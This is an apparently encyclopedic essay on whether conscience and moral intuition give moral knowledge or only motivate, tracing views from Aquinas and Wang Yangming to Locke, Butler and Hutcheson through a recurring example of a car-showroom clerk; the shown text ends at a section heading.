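# Conscience and moral intuition: source of moral knowledge or only a motive to act?

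## What is being asked when we ask whether conscience can be trusted

Conscience is a person's awareness, judgement or feeling that an act of their own is, or would be, right or wrong. It includes both remorse after a lie and reluctance before one. Philosophers and theologians have disagreed since at least the thirteenth century about what conscience contributes to moral knowledge. Some think it is a way of finding out what is right. Others think it applies principles a person already knows to particular cases. Still others think it supplies no information and only motivates people to act on what they believe. A closely related dispute concerns moral intuition, which is a moral judgement, or an impression that a moral claim is true, that doesn't rest on conscious inference. Both disputes belong to moral epistemology, the study of whether and how people know right from wrong.

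### The clerk and the gearbox

Suppose a clerk in a used-car showroom is told by her manager to keep quiet about one car's failing gearbox. A customer likes the car and doesn't ask about the gearbox. As the clerk reaches for the contract, she feels a pang, a tightness in the chest together with the thought that she must not do this.

On the *source view*, the clerk learns from the pang that her silence is wrong. She had the facts about the gearbox and she had her instructions, but she had not yet thought of her silence as wrong, and she did not deduce its wrongness from a rule. Conscience on this view gives knowledge of right and wrong that the person did not first reach by other means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conscience* links the idea to eighteenth-century writers who identified conscience with a moral sense or sentiment. Even on this view, conscience does not supply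 the non-moral facts. Broad (1940) pointed out in *Conscience and Conscientious Action* that a person with no conscience could forecast the consequences of an act as well as anyone else. The clerk has to learn in the ordinary way that the gearbox is failing and what a new one costs, and what she learns from the pang, if anything, is the moral side of the situation.

On the *application view*, conscience is only the application of moral principles a person already knows to a particular case. The clerk has known for years that it is wrong to deceive people for gain. She now sees that keeping quiet would deceive this customer for gain, and she concludes that it would be wrong. She learns something by drawing this conclusion, as a bookkeeper learns a total by adding up a column, but she already knew everything she needed to reach it. She can also make a mistake. If the manager has taken the cost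 of the repair off the price and the customer knows it, the clerk has misapplied a sound principle. Thomas Aquinas held a view of this kind.

On the *motive view*, the clerk judged the silence wrong while the manager was still talking, and the pang came afterwards to make her act on that judgement, so on this view conscience adds no moral information. A respectable argument for this is that to feel guilty about an act is to feel that it falls short of some standard, so the standard must exist before the guilt and cannot come from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on conscience raises the worry that this leads to a regress, because guilt presupposes a sense of duty and the sense of duty presupposes guilt. It answers that upbringing or an innate disposition could supply the original sense of duty. That answer seems right, but it also shows that the argument proves little. The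 clerk may never have consciously considered a standard she absorbed in childhood, let alone applied it to this sale, and the pang might be what first makes her aware of it.

So far all three views treat finding out and being moved as two events, whatever their order. Some philosophers deny that the two can be separated. John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century cardinal, wrote that conscience is both "a moral sense, and a sense of duty", but that its act is indivisible. More recently, John McDowell and Margaret Little have defended a related claim about virtuous people. Suppose a second clerk agrees that hiding the fault is wrong, but shrugs and sells the car. On their account, he lacks some of the first clerk's knowledge as well as her feeling, because if he had understood the situation as she has, he would have been moved.

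The clerk's experience doesn't settle which of these descriptions is correct. She feels the tightness and has the thought at the same time, and she can't tell by introspection whether the thought produced the feeling, the feeling produced the thought, or the two were a single thing all along.

### Being moved, being right and being informed

The question of whether the clerk can trust her conscience includes at least three questions: whether the feeling moves her to act, whether it is reliable, and whether she learns anything from it that she could not have worked out without it. People regularly argue for an answer to one of these and then assume an answer to another.

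Conscience clearly moves people, but this does not show that it gives them moral knowledge. *Conscience*, a textbook chapter from Open Book Publishers, gives the example of a tyrant who feels bound in conscience to kill all the mentally ill people in her country. Her conscience guides and motivates her, but nobody would say that she has moral knowledge. Broad makes a more general point using the fear of ghosts. People who believe in ghosts feel a particular kind of fear in a room they think is haunted, and even a disbeliever may feel it there while thinking it unreasonable. Likewise, someone who thinks there are no moral facts can accept that people have pangs of conscience and act on them, because a feeling can be strong even if there is nothing for it to detect.

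Reliability is the share of judgements of a given kind, made in given conditions, that are correct. The kind of judgement matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose the clerk considers keeping quiet about something in 100 sales, and that doing so would be wrong in 20 of them. She feels a pang in 16 of those 20 cases, and also in 8 of the 80 innocent ones. Her pangs are then correct 16 times out of 24, or two times in three. Her easy conscience is more reliable, since nothing is wrong in 72 of the 76 cases where she feels no pang. A pang is still useful evidence, because it raises the chance that the act is wrong from 20 per cent to about 67.

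Fallibility is therefore a poor reason for dismissing conscience. Coady (2023), in *The Significance and Complexity of Conscience*, compares it with memory and perception, which sometimes mislead everyone but which nobody proposes to give up. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that conscience *could* be reliable despite being fallible. To show that it *is* reliable, someone would have to count how often it is right, which was easy in the example only because the example stipulates which sales were wrong. A person can check a memory of where she parked by walking to the car. It is much less clear what the clerk could check a moral judgement against, other than more moral judgements.

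Another difficulty is that people mistake other feelings for conscience. Broad mentions fear of discovery and punishment, which a person may take for remorse. The clerk's tight chest might be dread of the customer coming back in a month with a lawyer. If so, it will track her chances of being caught, which have no fixed connection with whether she is doing wrong. Any estimate of how reliable conscience is depends on whether such feelings count as failures of conscience or as something else.

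It depends even more on what the word means. For some modern writers, conscience is whatever a person deeply and sincerely believes about right and wrong; the encyclopedia entry compares it to "an empty box" that will take any moral content. O'Shea, in *Modern Moral Conscience*, objects that this neutral sense developed late and that an older tradition valued conscience chiefly as a route to moral truth. If conscience is just deep conviction, then a tyrant's conscience works as well as anyone's, and its reliability depends on how often people's deep convictions are true. If conscience is by definition a capacity for getting at the truth, the tyrant either has a faulty one or is not using it. The definition at the head of this section rightly leaves the matter open, because otherwise the definition alone would decide whether conscience gives knowledge.

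The remaining question is whether the pang adds anything, since it can be reliable without doing so. Suppose the clerk feels a pang only after she has correctly reasoned that an act is wrong. Her pangs would always be right, and anyone watching her face could learn from them, but she could not, because she would already know the act was wrong. For the source view to be true, the feeling must sometimes carry information that her other beliefs had not already given her.

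A state can easily be both a motive and evidence, so showing that conscience moves us does not show that it *only* moves us. Pain in an ankle stops a runner and is also her best reason for thinking that she has sprained it. Studies of guilt in children suggest that the anxiety that follows a misdeed helps them to hold back the next time, and a defender of the source view can accept this. The motive view requires the further claim that the feeling gives no information about right and wrong, and evidence that the feeling is powerful does not bear on that claim.

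Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, offers the most developed account of how one state could both motivate action and justify belief. He begins with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and no longer believes that they differ, so the appearance is not a belief. It is not the result of reasoning either, and without the measurement it would have been a good reason to think the lines unequal. Kauppinen holds that moral intuitions are appearances of this sort, but ones that consist in emotions: for an act to seem wrong is for it to feel wrong. Such a feeling inclines a person to act and gives her some justification, which other evidence can defeat, for believing that the act is wrong. In *Intuition and Belief* he argues mostly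 for the claim about motivation. The claim about justification depends on an argument he makes elsewhere, and it covers only feelings from a standpoint that any reasonable person could share, which excludes the clerk's irritation with her manager.

His account also suggests a way to test the motive view. A feeling whose whole function is to enforce a belief should agree with that belief. But a convinced utilitarian, who thinks the right act is always the one with the best consequences, may still find that it *seems* wrong for a doctor to kill a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. The motive theorist can reply that the utilitarian still holds some older belief, which the feeling enforces. That may be so, but without independent evidence of the older belief, this reply would protect the motive view against any counterexample.

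### Does a moral judgement move anyone by itself?

The motive view assumes a gap between judging and acting that conscience can fill. Whether this gap exists is a long-standing question. According to *internalism*, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily moved, at least a little, to do it. According to *externalism*, the connection may be dependable in practice, but it is not necessary. If internalism is true, the clerk's judgement already gives her some motivation to act, and conscience as a separate motive can at most add to it. If externalism is true, she could have made the same judgement without being moved to act, so something else has to explain why she was moved.

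The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates the case for internalism with a woman who pickets an abortion clinic and then, after long argument, comes to think abortion permissible. Everyone would expect her to stop picketing. Michael Smith argues that internalism explains this best, because externalists have to credit her with a general desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. He calls such a desire a fetish, because he thinks good people care directly about justice or about those they love. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replies that a person can want to be moral and also care directly about other people, and that the wish to be moral may be what leads the woman from her new judgement to her new desire. This reply seems adequate. The expectation that she will stop also holds only if she is good and strong-willed, so the example supports a reliable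 connection between moral judgement and motivation, not a necessary one.

Externalists point to the *amoralist*, who makes moral judgements and is indifferent to them. Internalists answer that the amoralist is insincere or has not grasped what "wrong" means. Coady thinks it plausible that there could be people who know perfectly well what is wrong, and why, and feel no remorse at doing it. If a theory of moral language rules such people out, he considers that a problem for the theory. He also uses the case against reducing conscience to judgement, because he thinks these people lack a conscience even though they know what is wrong.

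A more general argument about belief and desire lies behind this, and it also threatens the view that knowing and being moved are one state. A belief is supposed to fit the world and is at fault if it does not, whereas a desire is for the world to fit it and can persist without fault when the world does not. Followers of David Hume conclude that belief can never move anyone without a desire, and many add that no single state could be both. Little replies that one state could be both if the belief and the desire concern different propositions. The clerk might believe that the customer ought to hear about the gearbox and, in the same state, want the customer to hear about it. That removes the contradiction, though it does not show that anyone is ever in such a state.

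Kauppinen thinks that internalism is true of intuitions, which move people because they are emotions, and that externalism is true of moral beliefs, which a person can pick up from argument or hearsay and hold without being moved. This division is attractive because it explains why both sides have convincing examples. It also means that whether moral judgement motivates depends on whether "judgement" refers to an intuition or a belief.

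### Conscience and intuition

A belief is *non-inferential* when it does not rest on an inference from other beliefs. The clerk's belief that the customer is wearing a red coat is non-inferential because she simply sees the coat, whereas she infers from his old car outside that he does not have much money. The source view normally requires that at least some moral beliefs be non-inferential. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because a non-inferential belief may be false, may be caused by the believer's upbringing, and may take a good deal of thought to reach. A person may need to picture a case carefully before it strikes her one way or the other, and for this reason Kauppinen does not count quick gut reactions as intuitions.

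A judgement can be non-inferential even when there is a reason for it. Broad observes that it always makes sense to ask what *made* an act wrong, and that the answer will mention some ordinary feature, such as its being a misleading reply to a question. The clerk can respond to such a feature without using a belief about it as a premise. If she did use one, the application view describes her better.

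Conscience concerns one's own acts, while intuition may concern anyone's. If the clerk overhears a colleague selling another bad car and it immediately seems wrong to her, she is having an intuition. A *moral sentiment* is a feeling of approval or disapproval towards an act or a character. It can accompany either conscience or intuition, though the clerk would probably feel guilt towards herself and indignation towards her colleague. (Kauppinen uses "sentiment" for the standing disposition behind such feelings.) Coady warns against making too much of the difference between judging oneself and judging others. The clerk's conscience has a special authority over her own conduct, but she has every reason to condemn in others what she condemns in herself, just as Australians condemned their banks for laundering drug money.

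However, the difference between judging one's own conduct and judging someone else's may matter a good deal for reliability. The clerk knows more about her own intentions than about her colleague's, but she also has more reason to deceive herself about them, because she has a commission to earn and a manager to please. Studies in which people judge the conduct of strangers test their intuitions, and applying the results to conscience requires a further assumption.

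Two cases recur in the experiments. In the *switch* case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the *footbridge* case, the only way to save the five is to push one person off a bridge into the trolley's path.

Such cases are also a problem for the idea that intuitions are feelings, because someone who has considered a dozen of them may judge the next without feeling anything. Kauppinen replies that she has either an emotion too calm to notice or only an inclination to judge, one that belongs to a pattern that includes real anger and guilt in other cases. He may be right, but if a judgement made without any felt emotion can still count as the product of a sentiment, asking people what they feel about trolleys will not show whether he is.

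## Before 1700: conscience as knowledge, as inclination, or as both

### The inner witness

Greek and Roman writers gave conscience a smaller role than any of the three views of the clerk's pang does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Conscience* traces the idea to the Greek playwrights of the fifth century BCE. The Greek word *syneidesis* and the Latin *conscientia* both meant knowledge that a person shares with herself, as if she were two people, typically knowledge of her own fault. C. S. Lewis, who wrote a history of the word, compared this conscience to an inner witness. It testifies that a person committed a murder, but he has to know in some other way that murder is wrong. If Lewis is right, the ancient conscience supplied only the non-moral fact, which conscience does not supply on the source view.

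Eric D'Arcy, another historian of the idea, thought the ancient conscience was more like a judge than a witness, because it condemned a person's deeds as well as recording them. A judge needs a law to apply, so on D'Arcy's reading the ancients already connected conscience with some standard of right and wrong. But it judged only past deeds, so it would have included the clerk's remorse on the evening after the sale but not her reluctance as she reached for the contract.

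According to D'Arcy, the apostle Paul changed the idea of conscience by letting it direct future acts and by holding that it could be mistaken. In Paul's example of a mistake, some early Christians believed that eating meat pagans had offered to idols would defile them. Paul thought they were wrong, since the idols were not real gods and food makes nobody better or worse, but he held that they should still follow their consciences.

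Paul wrote that Gentiles, who had never received the law of Moses, carried its requirements in their hearts, and that their consciences bore witness to this. He did not think that conscience itself makes acts right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on conscience calls the moral knowledge that conscience gives indirect, because a person consults the law within her and has no direct access to God, who put it there. This helps explain how conscience could go wrong, but leaves open whether the mistake lies in the law she finds or in her reading of it. Medieval theologians took up that question using a distinction that came partly from a corrupted word.

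### One word becomes two

In his commentary on Ezekiel, Jerome discussed the prophet's vision of four creatures with four faces each. Most interpreters, he reported, took the man's face to stand for reason, the lion's for spirit and the ox's for appetite, the three parts of the soul in Plato's *Republic*. They took the eagle's to stand for a fourth thing above the others, the "spark of conscience". It makes people feel their sinfulness when any of the other three, including reason, leads them astray, and it did not go out even in Cain. Medieval manuscripts give its Greek name as *synderesis*, which most scholars now think is a corruption of *syneidesis*, the ordinary Greek word for conscience.

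The misspelling led to a philosophical debate because Jerome admits a few lines later that in some people *conscientia* has lost its place, so that they feel no shame at what they do. Synderesis, by contrast, survives in everyone, so medieval readers inferred that the two were different things. Peter Lombard alluded to the passage in his *Sentences*, a twelfth-century compilation of theology. During the thirteenth century, lecturing on the *Sentences* became a requirement for becoming a master of theology, so a generation of lecturers had to explain how synderesis and conscientia differed.

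The distinction is useful whatever the history of the word. Many wrongdoers agree that theft is wrong in general but see nothing wrong in what they themselves are taking. Separate names help us distinguish the knowledge they have kept from the judgement they have failed to make. Stephen Langton, later Archbishop of Canterbury, argued along these lines at Paris between 1203 and 1205. He thought that synderesis deals only with general principles, so remorse, which is always about a particular deed, must be the work of reason.

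### Philip the Chancellor's syllogism

Philip the Chancellor (c. 1170–1237), who licensed the teachers of theology at Paris, wrote the first treatise on how synderesis and conscience are related. He explained it by means of a *practical syllogism*, an argument whose conclusion says what someone ought to do. The major premise is a general principle and the minor premise describes the case at hand. Philip's example is the reasoning of those who wanted Christ dead:

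- Synderesis supplies the major premise: whoever falsely claims to be the Son of God ought to die.
- Reason supplies the minor premise: this man falsely claims to be the Son of God.
- Conscience draws the conclusion: this man ought to die.

In Philip's view synderesis cannot err, so the first premise is true. The argument is valid. But reason got the second premise wrong, and that error made the verdict of conscience wrong too. The people who reached this verdict still had an obligation to act on it, though a mistaken one.

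This model explains well how people with sound principles can reach terrible conclusions. It also covers the innocent version of the clerk's case, where her false minor premise is that silence would deceive the customer. But the example raises a difficulty that Philip did not intend. Few people today would accept its first premise, yet Philip assigned that premise to the part of the mind that is never wrong. Presumably it seemed as obvious to him as any other moral principle. If synderesis is infallible by definition, then a principle that turns out to be false never came from synderesis. A person therefore needs a way to tell which of her convictions did, and the syllogism does not provide one.

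Philip also hesitated over what kind of thing synderesis is. He connected it with the will, specifically what he called the natural will, the inclination towards the good in general that people have without choosing it. Yet he wrote that synderesis "correctly contemplates and wants what is good", which makes it both knowledge and inclination. It would have to be both, because he uses it as a premise, which requires knowledge, and says that it murmurs against sin, which requires inclination.

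### Bonaventure and Aquinas

Bonaventure (1217–1274), a Franciscan who lectured on the *Sentences* at Paris in the early 1250s, separated the knowledge from the inclination by placing conscience in the intellect and synderesis in the will. For him, conscience includes both verdicts on particular cases and an innate ability to see that the most general principles are true, such as that people should honour their parents and not harm their neighbours. Only the ability is innate. A child has to learn from experience what a mother is, and then that Mary is her mother, before the principle can lead her to honour Mary. Synderesis is a corresponding bias in the will towards what is morally good rather than merely useful.

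In Bonaventure's scheme, the clerk's thought that she must not do this belongs to conscience, and the discomfort that holds her back belongs to synderesis. He therefore holds something like the motive view, but about synderesis rather than conscience. His division is attractive because it easily accounts for how knowledge and inclination seem to fail separately. Someone may see what is right and not much care, or care a great deal about being good but have a false idea of what it requires.

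Bonaventure also thought that conscience and synderesis fail in different ways. Conscience cannot be mistaken about the most general principles, but it can go wrong when a person derives more specific rules from them or applies them to a case. For example, Jews had derived rules about pork and circumcision from the principle that one should obey God, with the help of instruction from God. Bonaventure thought that these rules no longer applied, so anyone who still felt bound by them had a mistaken conscience. Nobody ever loses synderesis, but ignorance, pleasure or obstinacy can stop it from having any effect.

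Thomas Aquinas (1224/25–1274), a Dominican, placed both synderesis and conscience in the intellect. In Question Sixteen of his *Debated Questions on Truth*, he describes synderesis as a natural habit, a standing readiness to grasp the first principles of action. People grasp these principles much as anyone who understands the words readily sees that a whole is greater than its part. Synderesis still inclines people to good, but through the principles it contains.

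Aquinas argues in *Question Seventeen* that conscience is the act of applying knowledge to something a person does, not a faculty or a habit. A sleeping man still has his moral knowledge, but he is not applying it. Aquinas distinguishes three ways of applying it, which together preserve most of the word's earlier meanings. A person may recognise that she did something, as the inner witness does. She may work out what to do, as Paul's idol-fearing Christians did. Or she may examine a past deed and accuse or excuse herself, as D'Arcy's judge does.

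Because Aquinas treats conscience as an application of knowledge, he can explain how it errs. Sometimes the minor premise is false because a person is mistaken about God's commands (he mentions heretics who think that God forbids oaths) or about civil rules of justice. Sometimes the premises are true and she reasons badly from them. The major premise is never at fault. His own example is the prediction in the Gospel of John that people will kill the apostles in the belief that this serves God. Synderesis supplied the killers with the true principle that they should worship God, and they added the false belief that killing the apostles would please him. This is a better example than Philip's, because believers of almost any period would accept the principle.

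Aquinas argues that synderesis must be infallible. All other knowledge rests on first principles, he says, so if those could be false, nothing that followed from them would be certain. Likewise, human action could have no integrity without a fixed standard to measure it by. But although reasoning has to start somewhere, its starting point can be false. At most, the argument shows that if people have moral knowledge that is certain, some of their principles are beyond error. Someone who doubts that anyone has such knowledge can accept this and still doubt that synderesis is infallible.

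Aquinas also has to keep the infallible principles very general. In his later *Summa theologica* he divides the natural law into primary precepts, such as "do good and avoid evil," which everyone knows, and secondary precepts, such as the prohibition of adultery, which vicious customs and corrupt habits can erase from the mind. "Do good and avoid evil" is too general to help the clerk with the gearboxes, and any principle definite enough to help her would be secondary, so a bad upbringing could corrupt it. The certainty that Aquinas claims for synderesis therefore does not extend to the kind of question people take to their consciences.

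Aquinas thinks that conscience applies principles, and that people grasp the first of these without inferring them from anything else. His version of the application view therefore depends on non-inferential moral knowledge, which he locates in synderesis.

### Whether a mistaken conscience binds

Conscience *binds* us if we do wrong by acting against it. Bonaventure held that conscience binds us either to do as it directs or to change it. In his view, when it directs something contrary to God's law, we must change it, and anyone who follows it instead commits a mortal sin. Aquinas held that even a mistaken conscience binds for as long as the mistake lasts.

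He argues that a command can bind someone only through her knowledge of it. He imagines an emperor whose orders reach people only through a proconsul, who issues no orders of his own. Anyone who defied the proconsul would then be defying the emperor, even if the proconsul had lied. In the same way, a person who does what she believes God has forbidden has decided to break God's law, whatever that law really is.

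This is a strong argument for the duty to follow conscience, but it has no bearing on whether conscience is reliable. It would work just as well if conscience were wrong nine times out of ten, because it concerns what the disobedient person is willing to do. Aquinas also argues that conscience outranks the order of a human superior because it binds by divine command. That would support the clerk against her manager, but it would also support her in the innocent case, where she has misunderstood the sale. The authority that Joseph Butler claimed for conscience in the eighteenth century likewise has no bearing on its reliability.

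Aquinas adds that following a mistaken conscience does not by itself make an action good. Whether the person is excused depends on the kind of mistake. A man who sleeps with another man's wife, honestly believing she is his own, is excused because his mistake is one of fact. Ignorance of the moral law does not excuse, because people have a duty to know it. A man whose conscience directs him to fornicate sins whether or not he does so, and seems to have no way of avoiding sin. Aquinas answers that he can avoid it by changing his conscience.

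The reply removes the contradiction, but the man would find it hard to act on, because he believes that his conscience is correct and so sees no reason to change it. Aquinas thinks that natural reason gives the man grounds for the opposite view, but concedes that it cannot be leading him to that view, since he would then no longer be mistaken. The advice is most useful to people who already have doubts.

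William of Ockham (c. 1287–1347) dropped synderesis. One suggested explanation is that he thought people acquire habits only by repeating acts, which would make an innate habit a contradiction. He still held that people must follow their conscience. Suppose a man takes proper care, judges that a beggar is in desperate need, and gives him money, but the beggar turns out to be a rich impostor. Aquinas would excuse a blameless mistake of this kind, but Ockham held that the act is virtuous, and that it earns merit with God if the man does it out of love for God. Refusing would have been a sin, and Ockham thought that someone who does what he is obliged to do deserves more than an excuse. That seems right, and it means that the praise a person deserves for following his conscience does not depend on whether his judgement is true. Kant later went further and dismissed the idea of an erring conscience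 as absurd.

### Wang Yangming on knowing and acting

Aquinas assumed that people can know what is right and fail to do it. He describes a man who judges that it would be evil to sleep with a certain woman but sleeps with her anyway, because the prospect of pleasure keeps his judgement from governing his choice. Aquinas places the fault in the man's choice rather than his conscience. Wang Yangming (1472–1529), a Chinese general, official and Confucian philosopher, would have said that the man did not really know it was wrong.

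Wang was reacting against Zhu Xi (1130–1200), whose commentaries every candidate for government office had to study. Zhu held that everyone is born with complete moral knowledge, but that something obscures it in nearly everyone, so people need to study the classics before they can use it reliably. In his view, knowing comes first, and acting on what one knows takes further effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wang Yangming* describes how the young Wang tried to apply what he took to be Zhu's method by contemplating some bamboos in search of the underlying order of things, and fell ill on the seventh day. In exile in 1508, he decided that he had been looking in the wrong place, since everyone already had the moral knowledge he had been seeking.

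Wang later called this innate knowledge *liangzhi*, often translated as "pure knowing". The term comes from the ancient Confucian Mencius, who applied it to the love that small children have for their parents without learning or thinking about it. Lederman (2022), in *The Introspective Model of Genuine Knowledge in Wang Yangming*, interprets Wang's liangzhi as a faculty much like conscience, which always knows whether a person's own inclinations are right or wrong. On this reading, it knows this automatically, through a kind of bodily experience of the inclination, even in a thief. This is a bolder claim than any that Aquinas made for synderesis, because it covers each inclination as it arises and not only general principles. If it is true, the clerk needs no syllogism to find out that her urge to keep quiet is wrong, and she might know it through the tightness in her chest.

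Wang argued that everyone shares this moral awareness, using another example from Mencius in which people who see a child about to fall into a well feel alarm and compassion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that some people with antisocial personality disorder apparently never feel compassion. Such people are a problem for Wang and probably for Bonaventure, who thought that everyone's will has a bias towards the good. They are less obviously a problem for Aquinas, because a person might grasp a moral principle without feeling compassion.

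Wang argued for his best-known doctrine, the unity of knowing and acting, mainly by comparison. When someone smells a foul odour, the smelling is knowing and the hating is acting, and she hates it as soon as she smells it, without first deciding to. A person with a stuffed-up nose may stand in front of the same object without disgust, but he does not know the odour. Wang thought the same was true of good and evil. He added that people know pain, cold and hunger only by having felt them, so that someone who merely talks correctly about respect for parents does not yet know what it is.

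The argument from hunger shows at most that a person must have been hungry at some time to know what hunger is, since she still knows it after lunch. The comparison with odours is better. It suggests that recognising something as bad involves being repelled by it, but a person may be repelled and still stay in the room, so the comparison supports less than the doctrine seems to claim. Wang avoids this difficulty by counting hatred of the odour as acting. The unity of knowing and acting then comes close to internalism, and it is compatible with doing what one hates.

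The obvious objection to Wang Yangming's view is weakness of will. In the encyclopedia's example, a student who has plagiarised an essay tells a disciplinary panel that he knew it was wrong but badly wanted an easy A. Zhu Xi and Aristotle would have accepted this account, but Wang Yangming would not: "Those who 'know' but do not act simply do not yet know." In the seventeenth century Wang Fuzhi complained that what Wang Yangming called knowledge was not knowledge. If Wang Yangming reserves the word for knowledge that leads to action, his doctrine has no counterexamples but becomes trivial.

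Lederman tries to defend Wang against this charge by arguing that he had a separate account of "genuine knowledge", which a person has only when her beliefs are free of a certain kind of conflict. On this reading, Wang also claimed that freedom from this conflict goes with freedom from conflicting motives, which in turn goes with acting well. Those claims could be false, so the doctrine is not trivial. But if even a thief knows through liangzhi, then so did the plagiarist, and something very like weakness of will returns as a conflict between what he knew through liangzhi and his other beliefs.

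A better counterexample would be a wrongdoer with no such conflict, who sees clearly that his act is wrong, tells himself no comforting stories about it and does it anyway. Coady's people who know what is wrong and feel no remorse might be like this, if they exist. Aquinas's man is a less clear case, because in *Question Sixteen* Aquinas says that passion so absorbs the sinner's reason that he fails to apply the general principle when he chooses. Aquinas and Wang may therefore disagree less about what happens in the man's mind than about whether what remains there counts as knowledge.

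Scholars also disagree about what liangzhi gives knowledge of. Lederman takes genuine knowledge to concern only a person's own mind, whereas on what he regards as the prevailing English-language interpretation, it sometimes includes awareness of the person's situation. *Action Just Is Knowledge* (2025) offers another account, in which knowing and acting form a single whole that also includes the body and the surrounding world. If Lederman is right, the clerk could be sure through her liangzhi that her motive for silence is bad, but she could not learn from it whether the customer has already heard about the gearbox. She might then be perfectly aware of her own motives and still treat the customer wrongly.

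In the eighteenth century, Dai Zhen accused both Zhu and Wang of encouraging people to treat their own opinions as the verdicts of an infallible moral sense. Wang could reply that liangzhi is never wrong and that people mistake selfish desires for it. That reply has the same problem as Philip's first premise, because each person would still need to tell liangzhi from selfish desires. Wang advised people who doubted their knowledge to stop refusing to see what they already knew, but this would not correct a sincere bigot, who would believe he was already following the advice.

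## 1690 to 1790: the moral sense and the demand for a test

### Locke's opposite consciences

Aquinas, Bonaventure and Wang Yangming thought that people have some moral knowledge, or a readiness for it, from birth. John Locke (1632–1704) argued that people are born with none. In *No Innate Practical Principles*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he takes up the objection that conscience proves him wrong, since it troubles people who break moral rules. He replies that conscience is "nothing else but our own opinion or judgment" of whether our acts are right. Conscience works the same way whether people reach that opinion by reasoning or pick it up from their upbringing, company and the customs of their country. If conscience proved that a principle was innate, opposite principles could both be innate, because some people conscientiously do what others conscientiously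 avoid.

Locke adds examples of people who did terrible things without remorse. Some, such as peoples who fattened and ate children, come from travellers' books and deserve little trust. Others are harder to dismiss, such as soldiers sacking a town, who rob and murder cheerfully once nobody will punish them, and the Greeks and Romans, who left unwanted infants to die and saw nothing wrong in it. Locke accepts that a person may break a rule he knows and show by his fear or shame that he knows it. But he thinks a whole society could not openly approve of breaking a rule that every member knew for certain to be binding.

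Aquinas could have accepted most of this, since he had conceded that bad customs can erase the more specific moral rules. He would still have defended the principle "do good and avoid evil". Locke would have replied that nature does give everyone a desire for happiness and an aversion to misery, but that these are inclinations rather than truths. He did not think these inclinations were moral either, because he expected natural appetites to overturn all morality if left to themselves.

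Locke has another argument, which does not depend on what happened in Rome or Peru. It would be absurd to ask why the same thing cannot both be and not be, but someone who first hears that he should do as he would be done by can sensibly ask why. Locke infers that moral rules are not self-evident and that people must deduce them from some more basic truth. He does not doubt the rules, and he thinks people can prove them as they prove theorems in geometry. His own example raises a doubt about whether people get the rules this way. Asked why people must keep their promises, he says, a Christian will cite God's command, a follower of Hobbes punishment by the state, and an ancient philosopher human dignity. All three are surer of the rule than they are likely to be of one another's proofs, so at least some of them probably did not get the rule from a proof.

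Locke therefore holds an application view without the infallible principles on which Aquinas based it. When people's consciences tell them opposite things, as in Locke's examples, they cannot all be right, so conscience sometimes errs. This leaves open how often it errs, and whether people with better information or less at stake would err less.

### Butler on authority

Joseph Butler (1692–1752), an English clergyman who later became a bishop, thought that conscience differs in kind from every other impulse. In *Upon the Natural Supremacy of Conscience*, a sermon he published in 1726, he compares the mind to a state with a constitution. A faction may overpower the government without gaining any right to govern. Similarly, greed or anger may be stronger than conscience, but conscience has authority over them, and a person acts against his nature when he lets them win. Locke's soldiers would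 not be a counterexample if they had consciences but ignored them, because Butler claims nothing about how strong conscience is.

Butler grants that inquiries into the general rule that makes acts right have their uses, but he thinks a plain, honest man can do without them. Such a man need only ask himself, before he acts, whether what he is about to do is right or wrong. Butler has no doubt that almost any fair man, in almost any circumstances, will answer correctly. He considers two apparent exceptions, superstition and partiality to oneself. He admits that superstition may be something of an exception. He rejects partiality as an exception because it is a form of dishonesty, in which a man finds fair in his own conduct what he would find oppressive in someone else's.

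Butler's claim is easier to defend if it leaves out people who favour themselves. Suppose that 100 people ask themselves his question and 30 get it wrong, 25 of them because they favour themselves. If those 25 do not count as fair, then 70 of the 75 fair people answered correctly, and the success rate has risen from 70 per cent to 93 without anyone's judgement improving. The higher figure is useful only to people who can tell whether they are being fair. Butler offers some help with that, since the clerk with the faulty car can ask herself what she would think of a dealer who sold it to her brother. This checks self-interest without requiring a theory of ethics, but it would not have helped a Roman father who abandoned an infant, because he also approved when his neighbours did it.

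Butler's argument that conscience has authority, like Aquinas's argument that it binds, does not show that it is accurate. Butler connects authority with accuracy through God, who gave us conscience as our guide and presumably would not have given us a bad one. He relies on God again when he says that conscience and enlightened self-interest always recommend the same course, since he has to count the next life to make this true in every case. A reader who shares his theology has some reason to trust conscience on the whole. For anyone else, his argument from the constitution of the mind shows at most that people ought to obey their consciences.

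### Hutcheson's moral sense

Francis Hutcheson (1694–1746), a Presbyterian from the north of Ireland who ran an academy in Dublin, argued in *The origin of our ideas of virtue or moral good* (1725) that people can know right from wrong without deducing it, because they have a *moral sense* just as they have senses of sight and taste. By a sense he meant a natural power to receive simple ideas without choice or reasoning. Tilley (2012), in *Exciting Reasons and Moral Rationalism in Hutcheson’s Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*, gives the example of the sweetness a person tastes on biting into a strawberry. In his view, when someone believes that an act came from benevolence, the belief causes her to approve of the act at once, without any inference.

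Hutcheson argues mainly against the theory that people approve of whatever benefits them. He points out that a productive garden may be as useful to its owner as a generous friend, yet she does not feel the same about both. If two men do her the same service, one out of affection and the other for his own profit, she will think quite differently of them. People also admire characters in remote countries and past ages who can do them no good. A defender of the theory may reply that they are imagining how useful such a person would be to them. Hutcheson answers that they might equally imagine finding a treasure, and nobody admires a man for having found one.

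The moral sense also escapes most of Locke's attack on innate principles, because it is a power rather than an innate truth. A child can have a moral sense before noticing other people's motives, just as she can have a sense of taste before she has tasted a lemon. Locke had allowed that nature makes some things pleasant to us and others unpleasant, and Hutcheson in effect extended this to people's characters. He thought God had good reason to give us a moral sense, since few people could work out by long chains of inference which acts would be best for them.

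The moral sense responds to anyone's acts, so it is a faculty of moral intuition. Conscience is this sense applied to one's own conduct. Hutcheson says that the moral sense will cause perpetual remorse in a man who pursues only his private interest.

### Burnet's demand

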